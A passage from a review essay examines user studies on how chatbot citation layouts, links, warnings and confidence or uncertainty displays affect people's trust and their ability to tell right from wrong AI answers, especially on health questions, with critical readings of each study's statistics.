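|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed list | Behind a button above the reply | No | No |
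| Hover card | In a box that opened when the user pointed at a citation | No | Yes |
| Footer | In a list at the end of the reply | Yes | No |
| Aligned sidebar | Beside the text, level with the citation | Yes | Yes |

In every layout, clicking on a citation or a source card opened the source. Participants first watched a video about their layout. They then had to exchange at least four rounds of messages with the chatbot and write an essay of at least 50 words that cited at least four different sources. About 61% stopped after the required four rounds, and essays averaged between 119 and 135 words, depending on the layout.

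### Previews and full sources

| Average per person | Collapsed list | Hover card | Footer | Sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times they pointed at a source card | 5.5 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| Times they opened a full source | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Times they opened one per round | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Seconds spent reading full sources | 69 | 23 | 41 | 52 |

People opened a full source less than once per round in every layout. The group averages differ almost fourfold, although He and Liu describe the rate as uniform. The average was highest for the collapsed list, where sources were hardest to see. Perhaps people clicked there because it was the quickest way to learn anything about a source, while a preview was enough for them in the other layouts. A few keen readers may also account for much of the difference, since the amount of reading varied greatly within each group.

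With the hover card, people opened 1.2 sources on average but had to cite at least four. They therefore opened less than a third of the sources they cited, and must have relied on a preview or the chatbot's own account for the rest.

The sidebar seems to have kept sources in people's minds while they wrote. After writing, people with the sidebar looked at a source as their next recorded action 52% of the time, compared with 32% for people with the collapsed list. Some of this difference may be accidental, because a pointer crossing the screen can easily pass over source cards that are always visible.

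### What the essay scores can miss

He and Liu had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, score each essay on six skills: combining several sources, weighing the strength of evidence, dealing with counterarguments, relying on facts more than opinions, drawing specific conclusions and avoiding logical fallacies. The method comes from earlier research, and they say it is about as reliable as human experts. They don't report having people score a sample of these essays.

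Even an excellent marker would see only the finished essay, and 120 words leave little room to show six skills. The chatbot had instructions to present several viewpoints fairly, so a participant who copied its balanced wording could look like a careful thinker. If another participant opened a source, found it weak and left it out, the essay wouldn't show that. An essay can also get credit for relying on facts that its cited page doesn't support, because the marker can't tell this from the text alone.

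The scores are still a fair way to compare the layouts, because the same model marked every essay. But a layout could raise scores just by making citations easier to collect and insert. The questions also had no correct answers, so discernment can't be calculated.

### When the sidebar did better

How well the sidebar did compared with the collapsed list depended on how many citations the chatbot gave during the whole session. He and Liu estimated that the sidebar had a disadvantage of 0.36 in the overall score and a gain of 0.02 for each citation, so the estimated difference for a session with n citations is −0.36 + 0.02 × n.

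| Citations in the session | Sidebar's score relative to the collapsed list |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.16 |
| 18 | 0 |
| 26 | +0.16 |
| 40 | +0.44 |

The figure of −0.36 applies only to a session with no citations, which couldn't happen because participants had to cite four sources. The estimated disadvantage disappears at about 18 citations. The average session had about 26, so a typical sidebar user was past that point.

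The crossing point of 18 citations is only a rough figure. The published 0.02 could have been rounded from any value between 0.015 and 0.025, which would put the crossing point between about 14 and 24 citations, and the estimates are also uncertain. The sidebar's advantage came partly from scores falling with the collapsed list. Scores rose by about 0.01 per citation with the sidebar and fell by about 0.01 with the collapsed list, although the decline was not significant.

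He and Liu think the sidebar worked as an external memory, which spared people the effort of keeping track of many sources, but mostly divided their attention when there were few. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because the experiment assigned the layouts at random but not the number of citations. People who asked the chatbot more questions generally saw more citations, and they may also have been more interested in the subject. The sidebar may therefore help people who explore a subject at length, whether or not any single reply has many sources. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that gives either two or ten citations per reply.

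As the number of citations increased, hover card users improved relative to collapsed list users at weighing the strength of evidence, perhaps because they saw one source at a time. This result was weaker and came from one of many comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

In a typical session, the sidebar was associated with slightly better essays, but people rated its sources as slightly less useful than those in the collapsed list. According to the published figures, this difference in ratings disappears only at about 35 citations. A company that chose its layout by asking users what they liked could easily choose the one associated with worse essays.

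The layout had no significant effect on how much people trusted the chatbot. He and Liu conclude that designers can safely make people work a little harder without losing their trust. That goes a bit too far, since a non-significant result doesn't rule out a difference. It's also unclear whether steady trust is good here, because nobody tested whether the chatbot deserved it.

The experiment compares four layouts for showing sources. It can't show that sources help, because every group had them. (The paper mentions a baseline and five conditions in places, but gives results for only the four layouts.) Participants also had to cite four sources, so even those who would normally ignore sources had a reason to look at them.

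### Answers with and without sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared answers with and without sources. They gave 308 US adults eight difficult questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Some answers were a single sentence, while others came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both. All the links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. The researchers let participants open the links but asked them not to search the web themselves.

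| What Theta gave | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3 points |

(Discernment is calculated here from the published percentages. It starts below zero because the team chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot test, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones.)

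Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as one would expect if being unable to check answers had been doing harm.

Sources helped less when answers came with an explanation, which is closest to ordinary use because chatbots nearly always explain their answers. In that case, adding three good links cut the share of wrong answers people accepted from 82.8% to 76.9% and barely changed the share of right answers they accepted (second and fourth rows).

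Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Some of this difference may be because more careful people chose to click. Even so, people who opened a link accepted the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time. They may have glanced at the page without finding the relevant passage.

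Participants also checked sources more often when a researcher was watching. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud to a researcher, and they checked sources 64% of the time when any were available, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Being observed may also have increased checking in Ramesh and colleagues' think-aloud study.

Explanations could also help people if they contained something to check. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent ones. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify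 the answer. But this kind of check works only when the explanation contains a visible mistake.

### Links as a signal of trustworthiness

When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised participants' average rating of how well it had justified the answer from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7. It also cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%. Some participants told Kim and colleagues that an answer seemed more credible simply because it came with sources.

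Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, measured this effect on a much larger scale. In spring 2024, they showed 4,927 US adults answers that Google's AI search had given to nine questions, mostly about public policy. One group saw the plain text, another saw the same text with links, and the remaining groups tested other features. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 7.

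Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. Both effects are tiny, and the main analysis overstates their certainty because it treats each person's nine ratings as independent. Li and Aral also reshuffled people between groups to see how often chance would produce differences this large, and got p-values of 0.03 for trust and 0.04 for sharing.

The researchers claim that links raise trust even when they are faulty. For seven of the nine questions, they made a second version of the answer with one faulty link, which was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. Trust was only 0.02 points lower for these versions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

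But the other links in those answers still worked. The experiment shows that one bad link among several didn't put people off. It doesn't show that they would trust an answer if all its links were bad. Many participants probably never found the bad link at all, since having links added only about one click for every three questions and six seconds of reading time per question. (People without a college degree, for whom links raised trust the most, may have had the most to lose.)

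In one answer, Google's AI search wrongly said that a tetanus booster every ten years was recommended for people aged 19 to 26, while the page it cited recommended it for a much wider age range. The link worked and the page was relevant, so only a reader who compared the ages would have noticed the error. A 50-year-old who trusted the answer might have concluded that they didn't need a booster. Li and Aral found the error while preparing the experiment and left the tetanus question out of their comparison of good and bad links.

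### How links can raise trust and reduce over-reliance

The two experiments don't conflict, partly because Li and Aral measured how trustworthy an answer seemed, while Kim and colleagues measured how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Rating an answer higher because it has links also isn't necessarily a mistake, since being able to check an answer makes it a little more trustworthy as long as somebody does check it.

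A link helps readers check an answer only if they open it. Those who don't open it see only that the answer has a link, which makes the answer look better whether or not it is right. Blanchard and colleagues make the related point that sources and explanations have different effects because sources make checking easier, while an explanation may only make an answer feel complete.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of 100 people would accept a certain wrong answer without links. Suppose also that adding links makes people who don't open one 5 percentage points more likely to accept it, and people who do open one 30 points less likely. If 25 people open a link, about 76 of the 100 accept the answer, so the links help. If only 10 do, between 81 and 82 accept it, so the links do slight harm. With these numbers, links reduce over-reliance only if more than one person in seven opens them.

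Nobody has measured where that line falls for real health questions. People opened links 26% of the time in the experiment with Theta, and students in Ouyang and Narechania's study clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references, so real use could fall on either side of the line.

All this assumes that the linked pages are reliable. If they repeat the chatbot's mistake, opening them gives people another reason to believe it. Kim and colleagues warn that low-quality or broken links could make an answer look more trustworthy. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that 30.6% of the citations they examined distorted their sources.

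People can also lose trust in an AI without relying on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that links each claim in an AI's answer to evidence in research papers. The 26 people who tried it on scholarly questions trusted the AI less than they did with an ordinary interface, but didn't significantly change how much they relied on it, possibly because they were short of time and did little editing. A change in trust is therefore a poor guide to how many wrong answers people will accept.

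Links may do less to raise trust when the subject is health. In Li and Aral's experiment, links had no significant effect on trust for the questions about universal health care and adult vaccines. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 5,151 people saw chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Some saw an indicator of the answer's sources or of the chatbot's confidence, and others saw none. Participants were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

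This is mildly reassuring about misplaced trust, though it may also mean that people rely on the answers too little. Warren and colleagues also found that the indicators slightly affected participants' first impressions, but the effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Outside an experiment, someone reading about a medicine usually doesn't get the correct answer afterwards, so they may act on their first impression.

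### Cues about who stands behind a chatbot

People may also judge an answer by what they know about the chatbot that gave it. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, tested one such cue with 491 people recruited mostly through a Chinese research website. Half read about "DocAI", a system designed and trained for medical consultation, and half read about "ChatAI", a general-purpose system. Each person also read a passage that stressed either the benefits or the risks of asking AI about health, and a report from an earlier user who had found the system better or worse than expected. Participants did not use a chatbot or see an answer from one.

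On average, people had a better attitude towards using DocAI, were more willing to use it and thought it less risky. The label accounted for about 5% of the variation in attitude and perceived risk, and 3% of the variation in willingness, after excluding the variation due to the other two passages.

These averages hide a large difference between groups. Among people who had read about the risks and then a favourable report, attitudes were 1.2 points higher for DocAI on a seven-point scale. In the other three combinations, the label made little or no clear difference. When people had read about the risks and then an unfavourable report, it made them almost no more willing to use the system. A professional label may therefore reassure worried people only if something else supports it. (The statistical evidence for this pattern is weak, with p-values of 0.035 for attitude and 0.049 for willingness,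 so someone should repeat the experiment.)

The earlier user's report affected attitudes more than the label did. This is the endorsement shortcut that Metzger and Flanagin describe. It is weak here because a user can say whether a chatbot was clear and seemed careful, but may know no better than anyone else whether its advice was right.

Reading about the risks made people see much more risk, but on average it didn't make them less willing to use the system. Perhaps they thought the convenience was worth it. They were also used to the idea, since 455 of the 491 participants had already used AI for health information.

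The DocAI label identifies the system's purpose, but not who runs it or checks its answers. It resembles authority wording, but applies to everything the chatbot writes instead of a single claim. A hospital's name might be more useful, because a user could look up the hospital and find out whether its doctors had tested the system. This would apply lateral reading to the chatbot itself. The name still wouldn't show where a particular claim came from, so someone with a question about a dose would also need a source.

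The extra trust may be deserved if medical chatbots are more accurate than general ones. Liu and Zhang couldn't test this because their study didn't include any chatbot answers. A better experiment would give people the same mixture of right and wrong answers under both names.

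## Whether warnings and stated uncertainty improve judgment

Links and professional labels give people reasons to trust a chatbot. Chatbots can also show messages that give people reasons to doubt them, and many already display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" near the text box. These messages fall into four main types, which differ in how much information they give about the answer on the screen.

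| Type | What the melatonin reader might see | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "AI can make mistakes" | Some answers are wrong |
| Explanation of specific risks | "Chatbots sometimes give wrong doses, because they predict likely words" | The kind of mistake to look for |
| Doubt about one answer | "I'm not sure, but melatonin may help" | This answer may be wrong |
| Doubt about particular claims | The suggested dose highlighted in red | Which part may be wrong |

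A warning that stays the same whether the answer is right or wrong can help people tell the difference only by getting them to check. Statements of uncertainty that vary from answer to answer could help people without checking, but only if the chatbot usually expresses more doubt when it is wrong.

### When a stated certainty can be believed

A chatbot is well calibrated if its stated certainty matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers labelled 70% certain, about 70 should be right. If only 50 are, people who rely on the label will trust the answers too much, and if 90 are, they will be too wary. Nobody can judge calibration from a single answer, because even a well-calibrated chatbot will get about 30 of those 100 answers wrong.

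Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a chatbot's confidence labels are useful. Suppose two chatbots each get 70 of 100 answers right. The first labels every answer 70% certain. The second labels 50 answers 90% certain, of which 45 are right, and the other 50 answers 50% certain, of which 25 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. But someone with time to check only 50 answers could check the second chatbot's doubtful ones and find 25 of its 30 mistakes. With the first chatbot, they would have to pick answers at random and find about 15.

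### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of stated doubt on medical questions. (Some of the same researchers later ran the experiment with Theta.) In September 2023, 404 US adults answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", which the researchers had taken almost unchanged from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could use any resources, including the links in the answers.

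One group saw AI answers that stated no doubt. In the second group, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In the third, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The fourth group saw no AI answers.

| | Plain answers | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
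| Gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more questions right, and both effects were statistically significant. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. But the two groups that saw doubt didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results are weak evidence that the choice of pronoun matters.

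Kim and colleagues also analyzed the AI's right and wrong answers separately, though they hadn't planned to in advance. Discernment can be calculated from their estimates.

| Group and answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 67.0% | 22 points |
| First-person group, answer without doubt | 92.2% | 56.4% | 36 points |
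| First-person group, answer with doubt | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41 points |
| Impersonal group, answer without doubt | 94.8% | 67.2% | 28 points |
| Impersonal group, answer with doubt | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31 points |

By these figures, people who saw doubt expressed in the first person became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just warier. Impersonal doubt mostly made people warier, since they accepted fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

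The improvement is surprising because Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers would express doubt, so a doubtful answer was as likely to be right as any other. People couldn't have improved simply by rejecting the doubtful answers, so they probably improved by checking more. In the first-person group, people said they had relied on the AI for 57% of the doubtful answers and 73% of the others, and had searched the web for 34% and 23% respectively. Expressing doubt can therefore help even when it is badly calibrated, if it leads people to check a source they can use.

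Most of the first-person group's advantage also appeared on answers that expressed no doubt. Perhaps seeing a few doubtful answers made people more careful with all of them, in which case the phrase worked partly as a general warning. (The estimates come from separate statistical models and have wide margins of error, so chance may explain some of this.)

Adding expressions of doubt to answers at random would help less with a more accurate chatbot. In the first-person group, adding doubt to an answer raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. The two effects cancel out if the AI is right about 74% of the time. For impersonal doubt, they cancel out at about 57%. These figures are rough, but current chatbots get most ordinary health questions right, so expressions of doubt would have to be targeted at answers likely to be wrong to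 do more good than harm.

The group without AI answers had the highest accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that people were better off with an AI that expressed uncertainty than with no AI. An estimated 93% of that group's answers drew on a web search. The comparison is unfair to chatbots in general because the AI in the experiment was wrong half the time.

Participants overstated how much they checked. They said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the answers, but they clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. One explained that if a link's title agreed with the AI, they "assumed it was the right answer".

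### Explaining what can go wrong

Participants had to guess why the AI expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 who saw it do so, 102 thought it had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. Ten thought the question was difficult. A few thought the AI was avoiding legal responsibility or trying to seem human, beliefs that give people little reason to check the answer.

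Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether explaining the risks of chatbots more fully helps. In a preregistered experiment, they randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group saw only the standard line, "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of a chat screen. The other four first read a series of cards.

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| 1 | The standard warning only |
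| 2 | General risks of language models |
| 3 | Risks of using language models for health |
| 4 | General risks, after cards on how the models work |
| 5 | Health risks, after cards on how the models work |

Each risk card named a risk, gave an example conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. In one example, someone says they and their partner are thinking about starting a family, and the chatbot replies with advice for "you and your husband". The cards on how models work explained, for example, that models rely on probability and that their statements are hard to trace to a source.

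All participants then read the same five conversations, about pre-diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. Afterwards they rated their trust in chatbots for health information and their confidence in deciding when to use them.

| Average rating (of 5) | Standard warning | Risk cards (four groups together) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
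| Confidence in deciding when to use them | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The fall in trust was moderate and very unlikely to be due to chance. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones did, although the general cards also used health examples. Explaining how the models work may have lowered trust slightly more, but that result wasn't significant (p = 0.071).

Zhou and colleagues expected the cards to make people more confident about when to use a chatbot, but confidence was fairly high and stayed about the same. People's written comments may explain why. Many concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. One person wrote that the unreliability of chatbots "seems to make it useless or require a structured way of using it".

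### Lower trust and better decisions

The study measured trust and confidence, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't test whether people made better decisions. People became more wary, but nobody had to accept or reject an answer, so the study can't show whether they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Greater wariness could still be an improvement if people had trusted chatbots too much. Zhou and colleagues think they had, because in the group with only the standard warning, those who knew least about language models trusted them most. The cards brought these people's trust closer to that of people who knew more. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the more knowledgeable people had the right amount of trust. The study also measured knowledge with only two multiple-choice questions, and someone who knows that a model predicts the next word may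 not know how often it is wrong about arthritis.

Confidence is even harder to interpret. The people who knew least were also the most confident about when to use a chatbot, so a warning that lowered their confidence might have helped them. Higher confidence would have been a benefit only if their decisions had improved too. The cards were associated with higher confidence among people who knew more about language models and lower confidence among people who like to avoid hard thinking, but these tests were exploratory.

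Some evidence suggests that the cards would change where people look for health information. Compared with the standard-warning group, people who read the cards leaned less towards chatbots and more towards traditional search for medical questions and help managing a condition. This might help them, since people using their usual sources in the Oxford trial were better at naming conditions than chatbot users were. People preferred chatbots for company when lonely, whether or not they had read the cards.

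Some of the fall in trust may also come from the study setting, since people who have just read a series of cards about the dangers of chatbots can probably guess what the researchers expect. Outside a study, few people would read such cards before asking a chatbot about a rash.

The experiment can't show whether the standard warning has any effect, because it had no group without one. The closest evidence comes from the sign beside Aida's false health claims, which made almost no difference to trust.

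### Showing uncertainty for answers, steps and words

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more precise statements of uncertainty and measured people's decisions. Its 192 US participants, nearly all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether uveitis (inflammation inside the eye) is a common symptom of a type of arthritis. Each question came with an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could open links and use a Google search panel beside each answer.

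All four groups of 48 people read the same answers, but the uncertainty appeared at different levels of detail.

- One group saw no uncertainty.
- The second saw a percentage and a red bar for the whole answer.
- The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- The fourth saw uncertain words in red and could move a slider to highlight more or fewer of them.

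| Where the uncertainty appeared | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31 points |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 22 points |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30 points |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31 points |

The displays made no significant difference to how well people told right answers from wrong ones, although the figure for the whole-answer display was worse. Overall accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group. With 48 people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

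Highlighting words made people agree with more of the answers (73.0%, compared with 67.4% in the group that saw no uncertainty), and the increase was about the same for right and wrong answers. Perhaps the many unhighlighted words looked as though someone had approved them. The highlighting was also a poor guide to accuracy, because it showed how unlikely the model had been to choose each word. A true statement can contain unlikely words when there are several good ways to phrase it, and a fluent false statement can contain few.

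The diagram of reasoning steps made people check less, though it didn't make them more accepting. People who saw it opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The paper gives lower rates for the diagram group in another analysis, so the direction of this effect is more certain than its size. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a kind of internal check in place of an external one.

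People who saw uncertainty stated for the whole answer or for its steps were also less confident in their own final answers. That may be a small benefit, since they were wrong more than a third of the time. Outside an experiment, someone who is less sure might ask a pharmacist.

### Why better-aimed checking didn't raise accuracy

Participants complained that the AI's certainty "did not always match the quality of its answers". The whole-answer uncertainty score was 42% when the chatbot wrongly said that blood clots in deep veins are a common side effect of a contraceptive pill, but 52% when it correctly said that uveitis is a common symptom of the type of arthritis in the question. Someone comparing the two scores would have trusted the wrong answer more.

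But the scores weren't useless. The four wrong answers had uncertainties of 42%, 55%, 75% and 87%, while three of the right ones had 7%, 21% and 52%. Anyone who did no checking and simply rejected every answer above 50% would have got at least five of the eight questions right. People who saw those scores, and could also search the web, got an average of 4.9 right. (Eight questions are far too few to establish how well calibrated a chatbot is.)

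The scores also seem to have helped people decide what to check. People reported searching the web for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones with the whole-answer display, and for 34% and 16% with the diagram. Neither the group not shown uncertainty nor the people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment showed a significant difference between wrong and right answers.

People directed more of their checking at the wrong answers but still didn't get more questions right. The questions were probably too hard for many of them to answer by searching. One participant described checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar result from Zhang and colleagues. Confidence scores led people to accept the AI's high-confidence advice more often than its low-confidence advice, but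 didn't improve their decisions. People struggled with the same cases as the AI, so knowing which cases were doubtful didn't help them.

Villavicencio and colleagues' participants also had less room to improve than those in Kim and colleagues' 2024 study. When answers included no stated doubt, they accepted 52% of the wrong ones, compared with 67% in the 2024 study. Many said they already knew that AI makes mistakes. This may explain why stated doubt helped only in the 2024 study, although the studies also differed in their participants and in whether doubt was expressed in words or numbers.

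### What people think "85% confident" means

A well-calibrated confidence percentage can still mislead people who misunderstand it. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young Americans about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and so saw no need to check. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

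If a chatbot's 87% uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer means an 87% chance that the answer is wrong, people should logically favour the opposite answer. Probably few people read it that way. They may have taken the figure as a general sign of difficulty.

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, confidence labels affected people's accuracy ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small. On a five-point scale, people rated answers labeled high-confidence 3.77 for accuracy and answers labeled low-confidence 3.62. Their ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. Since right and wrong answers could both have either label, the labels made people more or less trusting without helping them tell the two apart.

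One of the wrong answers recommended starting a blood pressure drug at 500 mg twice a day, when the correct starting dose was 100 mg. A high-confidence label on an answer like that could do more harm than no label. But confidence labels had weaker effects on medical answers than on the others, and participants only had to rate a screenshot, not act on it.

Specialists can miss errors too. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified images of blood cells with help from an AI that displayed uncertainty scores. They agreed with it in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. In half of those responses, the AI had displayed low uncertainty, so the scores were falsely reassuring.

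### A reason for the doubt and somewhere to check

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 regular AI users, and 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice. But people who know an answer is doubtful must still decide whether to ignore it, accept it anyway or look elsewhere, and a confidence percentage doesn't help them choose.

In a study by Villavicencio and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrongly told participants that the US drug regulator, the FDA, had approved spironolactone for acne. Doctors do prescribe it for acne, but "off-label", meaning the regulator hasn't approved that use. The display that rated the answer as a whole gave an uncertainty of 55%. A more useful note might have been: "Doctors often prescribe this drug for acne, but I'm not sure the FDA has approved that use. The official prescribing information lists the approved uses."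 A reader would then know which claim was in doubt, why it was easy to get wrong and where to check it.

People could have checked the answer against its list of sources, which was already on the screen. The list included "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne" and "Spironolactone prescribing information". The first title contradicts the answer for anyone who knows what "off-label" means. Neither the score nor the answer directed people to that source.

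Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, make a similar argument about long AI answers in general. People who see that something is uncertain still have to find the doubtful part, understand what is wrong with it and decide what to do. When 12 people read AI-written biographies and explanations of events and science, those who lacked background knowledge often felt unsure about everything and couldn't pick out a particular claim to question. Someone reading about an unfamiliar illness may well have the same problem.

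Mei and colleagues built a tool that picks out the passages most in need of attention, explains the concern and suggests a response. In a test with 18 people, the tool made checking more efficient and less tiring than a display that showed only confidence levels. The study was small and didn't concern health, but it suggests that people can make better use of stated uncertainty when they know what is uncertain.

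Giving a reason for doubt without a source could do harm. People who saw the diagram of arguments for and against each answer opened fewer links and did fewer searches than people who were shown no uncertainty. A chatbot's reason for doubt also comes from the same model as its answer, so it may be wrong or invented. If the chatbot says that trials of melatonin disagree, the reader needs to be able to open a review of those trials and check.
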